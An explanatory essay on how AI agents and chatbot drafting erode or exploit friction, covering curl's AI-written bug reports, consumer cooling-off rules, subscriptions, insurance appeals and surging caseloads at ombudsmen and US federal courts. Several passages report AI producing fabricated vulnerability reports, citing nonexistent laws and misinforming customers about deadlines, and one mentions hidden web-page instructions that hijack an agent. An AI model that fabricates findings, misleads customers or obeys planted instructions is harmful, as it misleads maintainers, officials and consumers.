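During 2025, curl's small team of maintainers received more and more vulnerability reports that AI had made up. One described a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that when Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public helped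 only a little. The project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

By April the made-up reports had almost disappeared, but the total was higher than ever. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. The end of the bounty removed one reason to send junk, but AI models were also getting better, so it is hard to know which of the two improved the reports.

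In May curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. For several days in October it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). Each report takes hours or days to assess. Even at three hours each, ten a day would keep almost four people busy full-time.

Many people have told Stenberg to ignore the AI "slop". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that he can't, because the reports are typically accurate and leaving real flaws unfixed would put users at risk. He also wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so rejecting those with signs of AI would mean rejecting them all.

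Many bug reports now include a reproducer, a piece of code that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be difficult, but an AI can now write one from a prompt or two. A reproducer is therefore little evidence of the sender's skill, though maintainers can still run it to see whether the fault is real. They then have to decide whether the fault is a security risk. AI judges this badly, and human reporters often do too.

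A batch of reports in November shows how much of the work now lies in that judgment. curl had joined a free service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open-source software for flaws, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

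Since 26 October the project has also asked people to report only serious flaws privately and to post those of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below the serious level. Stenberg accepted that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but the maintainers were close to their limit and he saw no way to avoid it.

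Proposed changes to curl's code have increased too, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents wrote. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals, whether or not they use AI.

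## Cooling-off periods and cancellation hassle

The effort of writing a bug report used to protect curl's maintainers, who had to read the reports. Other kinds of friction protect the person who faces them. A week's wait for a loan, for example, gives the borrower time to reconsider. A gym that accepts cancellations only by post also delays its members, but that delay benefits only the gym, which collects another month's fee.

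Designers call helpful inconvenience "positive friction." *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) describes waits and time-outs that help people resist things they know they shouldn't do. Amazon's One-Click button makes impulsive purchases easy by removing such a pause, and an agent that shops within a budget doesn't need even that click.

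Cooling-off periods come in two designs. A waiting period delays the act itself, so someone who buys a handgun today collects it next week. A right to withdraw lets the act take effect at once but gives the person a set time to undo it. An agent can do most of the work of undoing a purchase, but it can't shorten a waiting period, which requires time rather than effort.

### Waiting before an act takes effect

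The best-known evidence that a short wait can save lives comes from American laws that make gun buyers wait, typically two to seven days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes elsewhere, allowing for differences in poverty, alcohol consumption, background checks and other factors. They found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state.

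States choose when to change their laws, so something else could have caused the fall. Luca and his co-authors therefore also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that from February 1994 required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. The law forced 19 states to introduce a waiting period. The estimated fall for those years was again 17%. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun did not use another weapon instead.

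The results for suicide were weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7–11% in the main analysis, but the finding did not hold up when the model included a separate long-run trend for each state.

Later research tends to point the other way. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of gun laws from the fifth year after they began. It estimated that total gun deaths were about 5% lower with a waiting period, with a plausible range from 12% lower to 4% higher. Homicides were an estimated 1% lower, with only a 53% chance of any reduction. A research summary in *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* also described the evidence on homicide as limited and a reduction in suicides as more likely. A wait of a few days probably prevents some deaths, but the 17% figure is far from certain.

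Luca and colleagues suggest three ways in which a wait could work. The buyer's anger or despair may pass before the gun arrives, the opportunity to use it may pass, or someone with a short-lived motive may not bother to buy one. None of these requires the buyer to think about the purchase during the wait. An agent that filled in the order form for an angry buyer would therefore barely weaken the rule, because the gun would still arrive days later.

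A loan is different, because the contract itself is the danger. Suppose a borrower must apply, wait seven days and then confirm. Having to come back makes the borrower think again. If an agent confirms on the eighth day because its user said yes on the first, the borrower takes on the same debt a week later without having reconsidered it.

An agent can also start a cooling-off period before its user is tempted. Imagine a betting site where customers can raise their spending limit only after a seven-day wait, and where each approved increase is available for one day. A gambler's agent requests an increase every day and lets it lapse if the gambler doesn't need it. After the first week, an increase is always available, so a gambler who loses £500 on a Saturday night can raise the limit immediately, even though every request has waited the full seven days. Few people would keep this up by hand.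 The site could stop it by accepting only one request a month.

Busch (2026) suggests in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the law might require an agent to get fresh confirmation from a human for purchases above a certain value or of certain kinds of product. That would preserve the borrower's chance to reconsider in the loan example, provided that the request arrived at the end of the week and wasn't easy to dismiss as a routine notification.

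### The right to undo a purchase

American cooling-off rules date from the 1960s and were aimed largely at door-to-door sellers, whose customers were at home and so could not leave to escape the sales pitch. The usual rule gives the buyer three days to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that had to offer this right. Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 of them in 2010, and 200, mostly home improvement contractors, agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

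The sellers who answered may have been the more honest ones, with fewer customers who wanted to cancel. But in 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission surveyed more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something from a door-to-door seller or at a sales party in someone's home, and none reported having used the right to cancel.

The effort of cancelling only partly explains why buyers don't cancel. Among the few dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey who did nothing, 19% said that acting was too much trouble, but far more said they weren't that dissatisfied. About 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three-day cooling-off period had ended, so they had little chance to find a fault in time.

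Many buyers also overlook the right. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who gave only a written notice said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Buyers are also less likely to cancel because people value a thing more once they think of it as theirs and tend to dismiss signs that they chose badly. Some people buy because they expect to cancel if they change their minds, and then never do, so the right to cancel can help sellers close sales.

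An agent would remove some of these obstacles by recording the deadline, reading the notice and sending the cancellation. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an experiment in which about 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. An agent could ask its user the same question on the last day. It can't make its user less attached to a new sofa, though, so cancellations would probably rise a good deal but still not cover every purchase that people come to regret.

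The right may benefit consumers even if few use it. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers may offer better deals because buyers can back out, which would leave few buyers wanting to. But more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered his question about cost said that the right had cost them little or nothing, so the threat of cancellation seems unlikely to keep sellers honest.

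### Europe's withdrawal button

The European Union is more generous, usually letting people who buy online withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery, so the buyer has time to look at them. To withdraw, buyers often had to search for a form, write an email or work through a customer support menu, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

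Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their website or app. Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) requires sellers to label the function "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, display it prominently and keep it available for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer gives a name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation, then presses a second button to confirm. The Council of the EU (2023), which represents the member states' governments, explained in a document accompanying a draft of the rule that withdrawing from a contract should not be more burdensome than entering it.

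The rule was written for people who click, but it suits agents well because an order confirmation in the user's inbox contains nearly everything the form asks for. However, Busch points out that some agents place orders through a direct connection between computer systems instead of the shop's website, so they have no button to press. He suggests that sellers could have to offer an equivalent way to withdraw through the same connection. Until they do, an agent can withdraw by email, which ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* confirms is still valid.

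Somebody has to repack goods and send them back, and the buyer usually pays the postage unless the seller has offered to. A subscription or an online course doesn't have to be sent back, so an agent can do almost all the work of withdrawing.

Routine withdrawals would raise the prices sellers have to charge. For example, if each withdrawal cost a shop €12 for handling, inspection and repackaging, the shop might spread this cost over the orders that customers keep.

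| Withdrawals per 100 orders | Total handling cost | Cost per order kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €60 | €0.63 |
| 20 | €240 | €3.00 |
| 40 | €480 | €8.00 |

The cost of withdrawals per completed sale rises faster than the number of withdrawals, because the total is spread over fewer completed sales. Customers who rarely return anything pay for the returns of those whose agents order four lamps and keep one.

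Agents may also use the right to withdraw for reasons other than second thoughts, which the rule allows but was not meant for. For example, a buyer pays €100 for headphones, and ten days later the price falls to €90. The buyer's agent orders a new pair at the lower price and withdraws from the first contract. After €4 in return postage, the buyer is €6 better off. The shop loses €10 in revenue and spends €12 on handling, so it is €22 worse off. A direct refund of €10 would have been better for both of them, and shops that face many such agents may start offering one automatically.

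### Whose second thoughts count

When an agent makes the purchase, it is unclear whom the cooling-off period is meant for. Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* lists how cooling-off periods apply to agents' purchases among the open legal questions. Busch argues that users now make their decision earlier, when they set up the agent and tell it what it may buy, while most consumer protection still centers on the moment the contract is made.

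The existing rule works tolerably well for goods, because the 14 days start only when the parcel arrives, which may be when the user first learns of the purchase. For services, they normally start when the contract is made. If an agent signs its user up for a language course on the first of the month and mentions it on the sixteenth, the right to cancel has expired before the user learns of the contract.

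One way to close this gap would be to start the cooling-off period when the user learns of the purchase. The model rules discussed in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* give this some support, because they treat a digital assistant as a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense. A tool cannot reconsider a purchase, so only the user's reflection could matter. But the seller cannot see when the user read the agent's message. At the same webinar, the legal scholar Sophia Tang worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and an open-ended right to withdraw would add to that unfairness. It seems simpler to make the agent's provider report every purchase to the user promptly, along with the deadline to withdraw.

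According to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, British law already requires an agent to mention any right to cancel when it presents a product with its price and asks whether to buy it. An agent with permission to buy without asking doesn't trigger this requirement.

Someone who lets an agent buy printer ink has chosen not to think about the purchase, so requiring a period of reflection would be odd. The right to withdraw still helps that person correct mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong cartridge, a European user can withdraw without having to prove whose fault it was. American law gives no such general right for online purchases. Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, notes that it is unclear how the federal rule on disputed electronic payments applies when a user shared login details with an agent that then bought the wrong thing. That user depends on the shop's returns policy.

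### Subscriptions and sludge

A gym's rule that members can cancel only by post is a clear case of sludge, which is friction that keeps people from a better outcome. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge", let the people held back judge which outcome is better, so an expert's disapproval doesn't make something sludge. A form that stops someone from joining the gym may also be sludge if they would have been glad they joined.

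Competition does not reliably remove cancellation hassle. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) argue in *Micro-Costs* that small everyday demands on attention, such as verification codes, surveys and customer service menus, are often hidden when people sign up, so customers can't easily compare firms on them. A firm that is easy to leave has trouble convincing customers of that, since its rivals can advertise the same thing. They also think the burden falls most heavily on vulnerable people, who already spend much of their time on such demands.

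The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney estimated how much subscription sellers earn from customers' inattention by studying what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The subscription lapses unless the customer enters the new card number, so the customer has to act to keep it rather than to cancel it, and many people let it lapse. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

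The Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. In July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds. The agency had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for any rule with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million.

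An older law still requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and the agency kept enforcing it. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. That December the agency invited comments on a petition for a new rule. Germany already requires a cancellation button for subscriptions, which Taylor Wessing's *Withdrawal button as compliance risk for EU and non-EU businesses* (2026) describes as a forerunner of the EU's withdrawal function.

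An agent could give American subscribers much of the protection the court took away. It can spot a charge for a service its user hasn't opened in months, ask whether to cancel, and handle the chat in which the company offers three months at half price. Few figures exist on how often agents do this, so the evidence from replaced payment cards is the best available guide to what would happen if agents did it for everyone.

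Attentive customers would lose something too, because forgetful customers subsidise them. Suppose a streaming service has 100 subscribers who pay $10 a month, 30 of whom have forgotten about it. If agents cancel those 30 subscriptions, revenue falls from $1,000 to $700, while the cost of making the programmes stays the same. To get back to $1,000, the service would have to charge the other 70 about $14.29 each, assuming none of them left. Prices can therefore be expected to rise, but that is a poor reason to keep cancellation difficult, since the 30 never agreed to the subsidy and got nothing for it.

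Companies can respond with their own software. Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* warns that a firm's AI might wrongly tell a customer that the 14-day withdrawal period has expired. An agent that has kept the delivery date can dispute this more easily than most people can. Busch expects agents to be fairly resistant to tricks that work on humans, such as countdown timers, nagging and buttons that shame customers for leaving, though he regards this as unproven. He also expects new tricks aimed at the software, including hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an agent.

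A company could respond more crudely by insisting on speaking to the customer before closing an account. It has a legitimate interest in checking that the account holder asked for the closure. But a compulsory phone call during office hours would also bring back the old hassle, and it would be hard to prove whether the company required the call for security or to discourage cancellation.

### Insurance denials that few patients appeal

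An American whose health insurer refuses to pay can usually appeal, first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. To appeal, the patient must work out what the refusal letter means, gather medical records and make an argument by a deadline, often while ill. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

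Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans, often requires approval before treatment. According to KFF, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were fully or partly overturned and 883 were never appealed. Those 883 were probably correct more often, since people are more likely to appeal a decision that looks wrong. But if all of them had been appealed, even with half the success rate, about 360 more patients would have had some or all of their treatment approved.

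Several services now use AI to write these appeals. One of them, Claimable, has advertised a success rate above 80%. That is similar to the 81.7% in Medicare Advantage, where people presumably wrote most of the letters. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but it suggests that AI may help mainly by getting appeals written at all.

More appeals could also change how insurers decide claims, by making it unprofitable to refuse valid ones. Suppose a valid claim is for $500, and an appeal always succeeds and costs the insurer $100 to review. If 10% of patients appeal, refusing such a claim saves the insurer $440 on average, because it keeps $450 and spends $10 on reviews. If agents raise the share to 90%, the insurer keeps only $50 and spends $90, so it loses $40.

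The insurer's own AI can reverse that result. If software cuts the cost of reviewing an appeal from $100 to $5, the insurer spends $4.50 on reviews and comes out $45.50 ahead, even with 90% of patients appealing. Insurers began automating refusals well before patients had agents. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Where both insurers and patients automate, patients who still appeal by hand or don't appeal at all are at a disadvantage.

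### Would the person endorse it?

As a rule of thumb, friction is protective rather than sludge if the person who bears it would endorse it on reflection. Handgun waiting periods do reasonably well on this test, since Luca and colleagues cite polling in which a majority of gun owners supported them. But the test is incomplete, because much of the case for waiting periods is that they also protect other people, and their safety would count even if every buyer objected.

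Gambling self-exclusion looks like the easiest case because people ask for the friction themselves. In Britain, they can use a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't end the ban early. If one of them later tries to place a bet, their earlier decision to sign up takes priority under the test.

But the test justifies having the ban more clearly than it justifies keeping it for the full five years. Someone who has recovered after two years and wants to put £5 on a horse with colleagues may be as calm and thoughtful as on the day they signed up, and on reflection they no longer endorse the ban. The scheme can't reliably tell recovery from a relapse that sounds like recovery, so it holds everyone to the term they chose.

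Delegating to an AI agent weakens gambling self-exclusion by making unlicensed sites easier to reach. Licensed sites will turn the agent away as they would its user, but unlicensed sites may not. Finding an unlicensed site and getting money to it used to take enough effort that the urge to gamble could pass. Whether an agent should help with these steps depends on its duties to its user.

Some buyers have reason to want a rebate form, even though nobody filling one in is grateful for it. Suppose a shop offers a $50 rebate on a printer and 20% of buyers claim it, at an average cost to the shop of $10 per printer. A bargain hunter who always claims, and who counts the trouble as a $15 loss, comes out $35 ahead. If agents claimed for everyone, the shop could offer only $10 on the same budget, so the bargain hunter does better with the form as long as it puts other buyers off.

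The test should not count this endorsement, because bargain hunters are endorsing friction for other people. If everyone else's position stayed the same, they would choose not to keep the form for themselves, since their own $15 of trouble gains them nothing. So the form protects nobody who fills it in. It lets the shop charge careful buyers less than careless ones. People disagree about whether that is fair, but fairness is a separate argument from protection.

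The hardest of these cases is a bank's delay on a suspicious payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A victim in the middle of a scam often wants the money to go through at once, because the caller has convinced them that their savings are in danger. Their wishes at that moment are a bad guide, so the test has to be based on what they want when they are calmer.

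Even then, the answer depends on how well the bank chooses which payments to hold. Suppose it holds 100 payments, ten of which are frauds of £2,000 each. If the delay stops half of the frauds, it saves customers £10,000. If it also costs each of the other 90 customers £20 in trouble, the total is £1,800, and a customer who didn't know whether they would be one of the fraud victims should accept the delay. If the bank held 10,000 payments to catch the same ten frauds, the trouble would come to £199,800, and the same customer should refuse. People can therefore support a delay that targets likely frauds and resent one that holds payments indiscriminately, even though the wait feels the same.

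For the delay to work, the bank also has to reach the customer rather than their agent, and the customer has to be willing to talk. The bank uses the time to ask the customer whether somebody has told them to move the money. If the customer's agent takes the call and knows only that its user asked for the payment, it will truthfully confirm that the instruction was genuine.

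## When many people delegate at once: courts, complaints and public bodies

An insurer that receives a wave of appeals can start approving more claims. A court or an ombudsman has less freedom because it usually has to consider every qualifying case, with staff and money that someone else approved long before. It may handle any single request easily but fail when many people send one at once.

### How a small surplus becomes a long wait

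Suppose an office can decide 1,000 complaints a week and receives 900, so it soon clears any backlog from a busy week. Then AI makes complaining easier, and 1,100 complaints arrive each week. The office falls behind by 100 a week. After a year it has a backlog of 5,200, and anyone who complains then will wait more than five weeks before someone starts on their case.

Complaints rose by only 22%, but the wait will keep growing as long as more than 1,000 arrive each week. If the surge ends and arrivals drop back to 900 a week, the backlog will shrink by only 100 a week and take another year to clear.

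The people complaining can't see this effect. Each complaint takes up a thousandth of the office's week, or about ten minutes, so an extra complaint filed at the start of the year adds ten minutes to the wait for each of the 57,200 that arrive after it that year. That adds up to about 400 days of waiting, none of it done by the person who filed the extra complaint. That person may still have a good case.

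Longer complaints cause the same kind of problem as extra ones. If each takes 20% longer to handle, the office can decide only about 833 a week instead of 1,000.

| Complaints a week | Time each takes | Backlog after a year | Wait by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | as before | none | under a week |
| 1,100 | as before | 5,200 | 5 weeks |
| 900 | 20% longer | about 3,470 | 4 weeks |
| 1,100 | 20% longer | about 13,870 | 17 weeks |

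The last backlog is much bigger than the other two added together, because the office can use up its spare capacity only once.

Long waits used to partly limit themselves because people gave up or never applied. People have less reason to give up when an agent tracks their case. The agent may also ask for updates. If agents for all 5,200 people in the backlog each send one query a week, and a reply takes a fiftieth as long as a decision, the weekly replies take as much time as 104 decisions. The backlog then grows twice as fast.

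### A real backlog with several causes

England's Housing Ombudsman, which settles disputes between social landlords and their residents, has this problem on a large scale. According to its *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026), it accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020–21 and expected more than 13,000 in 2025–26, nearly six times as many, while its decisions grew only about fourfold. The plan calls the gap between cases and decisions a "determination deficit" and forecasts more than 21,000 open cases by March 2028 if nothing changes. The ombudsman expects 60% more cases in 2026–27, so even if it nearly doubled its decisions to almost 20,000, as planned, it would decide slightly fewer cases than it accepted that year. It is hiring almost 80 more caseworkers and, to pay for the work, raising the annual fee for landlords from £8.03 to £9.64 a home (Housing Ombudsman, 2026).

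The plan gives reasons other than AI for the forecast: past growth, higher standards for landlords, and more residents taking complaints to the second stage of their landlord's own process. Richard Blakeway, the ombudsman, called repairs the "single biggest driver of complaints", according to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. The plan's figures imply roughly 7,000 cases in 2023–24, so the caseload had already tripled when chatbots were still fairly new.

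AI may have added to the growth since then. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services*, Blakeway mentioned a sharp increase in referrals one August and said he had heard that residents might be using AI to escalate complaints. If so, AI could be part of one of the plan's own explanations, because residents who can get a second letter written in a minute are more likely to reach the second stage. In terms of the shop refund example, problems such as damp raised *b* by giving people a reason to complain, while chatbots may have lowered *c* by making it less trouble. The caseload alone can't show how much each contributed.

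Other complaint bodies also find it hard to separate the causes of rising demand. The Public Service Ombudsman covers the health service in England and British government departments. Its *Making a complaint* page reports a 31% rise in a year in complaints needing further investigation, and waits of up to eight months. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* links record demand to people feeling let down by services. Lesley Horton, the chief ombudsman for letting and estate agents, linked record demand at her office to the Renters' Rights Act, which made tenants more aware of what they could challenge (Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (2026)). She also said, in The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*, that AI had made relevant evidence harder to pick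 out of some submissions, but she refused to make people declare that they had used it.

*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reported that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people were using AI to file them. The figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a small news site rather than the bureau. Even if it is right, the rise may also have other causes. More Americans have been falling behind on credit cards and car loans, which gives them more to complain about, and firms that file in bulk for paying clients could produce a similar increase.

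Some officials blame AI directly. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman said in October 2026 that ministers and agencies had noticed many more people using AI to write requests for official information (*Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*). It said its own investigators were receiving complaints that seemed to be AI-written, some of which dwelt on trivial details or cited laws that don't exist. The next month, TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* described British councils and caseworkers struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints that had grown in number and length, with no extra budget to handle them. Caseworkers can easily see that letters have become longer and more legalistic, but it is harder for them to know whether the sender would have written without AI.

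### Eighty-four possible floods

The broadest search for agentic flooding is the August 2026 study by Schmitz and colleagues. Its definition of "agent" is loose enough to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

A language model searched for candidates in 12 countries, covering 13 areas of government from benefits to public consultations, and suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. To enter the dataset, a service had to pass three tests:

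1. There is a plausible and specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use.
2. An official statement or another good source describes a change in demand that fits. A rise in the figures is not enough by itself.
3. The public body, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

Only 84 cases remained after a person reviewed the results. Most candidates were excluded because nobody had publicly blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators, with 10.

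Of the 84 cases, Schmitz and colleagues classed 60% as involving more requests, 90% as involving more complex ones, and half as both. In 87% of the cases, the surge came from easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and people still did nearly everything else by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own had not yet had a visible effect.

That may partly reflect what officials can see. A 40-page complaint full of legal citations attracts attention, but an agent that ticks the boxes on an online form leaves the same record as a person would. If agents flooded simple forms, officials would see only more requests, which they could easily attribute to something else.

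Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and attributed most of the increase to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages, and there is no evidence that claimants' chances improved. In Japan, a public consultation on energy policy attracted so many submissions that officials blocked some by internet address. Although nobody wins a payment in a consultation, officials have limited time to read, so if every comment becomes ten times longer, each sentence gets less attention.

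Schmitz and colleagues say the dataset supports no causal or statistical claims. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The researchers still argue that AI is probably increasing demand for at least some services, because otherwise officials in many countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. But the officials may not have reached their views independently. They read similar news stories, and those with growing backlogs may find it more comfortable to blame chatbots than their own service. There is firmer evidence, from before chatbots, that people make more requests when requesting is easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

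### Which services are most exposed

By Schmitz and colleagues' reasoning, a service is most at risk when a successful request is worth a lot to the sender or creates a lot of work for officials, and when the difficulty of applying has so far limited the number of requests. Courts and tax administration both fit this description. In the Netherlands, for example, homeowners can object to the official valuation of their home, which affects their tax bill, and the authority must deal with each objection.

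A fixed limit on requests per person protects a service even if its forms are difficult. An agent can persuade more people to file a tax return, but it can't get anyone to file two for the same year. Freedom of information requests have no such natural limit, since one person can always ask for another document.

A surge in applications also does more harm where the budget is based on the assumption that many people won't apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a rise in claims would strain its budget as well as its staff. In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) thinks that government's regulatory and legal routes are also based on the assumption that many people won't use them.

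Freedman's question of whether the state can survive AI looks too gloomy on the evidence so far. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for more money, but the strain was modest compared with earlier mass campaigns, and they consider acute collapse unlikely. One reason is that a government can usually restore some friction when it has to, though this hurts the people who most need the service.

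### Americans suing without lawyers

American federal courts keep better records than most public bodies, so they are a good place to look for AI's effects. Anyone may file a civil case there without a lawyer, but few people used to, because the complaint has to show that the court has jurisdiction and give enough facts to survive an early challenge.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone representing themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year, the share reached 16.8% and the number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of about 23,200 a year before chatbots. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed roughly level.

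The increase came from people starting cases. The number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Most of the growth was in fields such as civil rights and foreclosure, where people had often represented themselves before and much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. The numbers changed little in fields such as patents and product liability, where writing a good complaint is a much smaller part of the work.

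Shah and Levy also ran detection software on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose each year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

The effect on the courts is less clear. The share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days stayed within its usual range, but each case produced more docket entries, which record every motion, reply, order and hearing. By spring 2025, a self-represented case averaged 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up 38% from 16.9 before chatbots. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the number rose by 23%. Because there were also more self-represented cases, the average court had 158% more entries to handle from them.

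In the backlog example, a court at its limit would have become slower. The federal courts may have had some slack, since total civil cases grew by only about 14%. Judges and clerks may also be spending less time on each filing, which would keep cases moving but might make decisions worse. Duration figures aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy link the rise to AI because a steady series broke suddenly and because of the kinds of case that grew. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there are no courts without chatbots to use as a comparison.

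Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is economic hardship. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. But people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Hardship could still explain some of the new plaintiffs, such as homeowners fighting a foreclosure.

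The other explanation fits better, because the biggest annual increase came in 2025, when the federal government was withdrawing from cases it used to bring on people's behalf. The consumer bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October, and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had stopped bringing new cases. People may have sued for themselves instead in consumer and civil rights cases, two of the fields where self-representation grew. This can't explain the increase in 2024, but it could explain some of the larger one in 2025.

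Georgetown Law also distrusts the detection software, which can mistake human writing for AI and had not been tested on legal documents. But the software flagged only one of 800 older complaints that AI almost certainly didn't write, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human-written legal documents for AI. If the software misses AI text that someone has reworded, the true share is higher than 18%.

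A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found nearly the same increase. Across about 2.8 million filings, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after it. The share had been almost flat before, and then climbed by about three percentage points a year. One would expect a gradual climb if more people were learning to use a new tool each year, though a worsening economy could produce a similar pattern.

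Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI writing in more than 12,000 complaints, such as sentences of very even length and words that chatbots favour. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others. They did not come mainly from a few habitual litigants, since 79% were from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints.

But they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those flagged and 53.6% of the rest, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Cohen-Sasson describes this as access to drafting without access to justice. A chatbot can supply citations for a case that has no legal basis, and the person filing it may not be able to tell.

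### Will courts respond by narrowing rights?

If AI makes drafting so easy that courts receive more cases than they can hear, judges may change the law to keep cases out. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel calls the rules they would use "legal thermostats". When technology or social change sends more work to the courts, judges and legislators tend to adjust procedure, and sometimes the rights themselves, until the courts can handle the load. They might demand stronger proof, for example, or treat more injuries as too small to justify a claim. Someone who gets into court with AI's help may then find that the right they came to enforce is weaker than it was.

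In a hypothetical example, 10,000 workers a year are underpaid and suing costs $2,000. Only the 1,000 who are owed more than that sue, which is as many cases as the court can hear. AI then cuts the cost to $100, and 6,000 workers find it worth suing. If the legislature responds by barring claims below $2,000, the court would hear the same 1,000 workers' cases as before.

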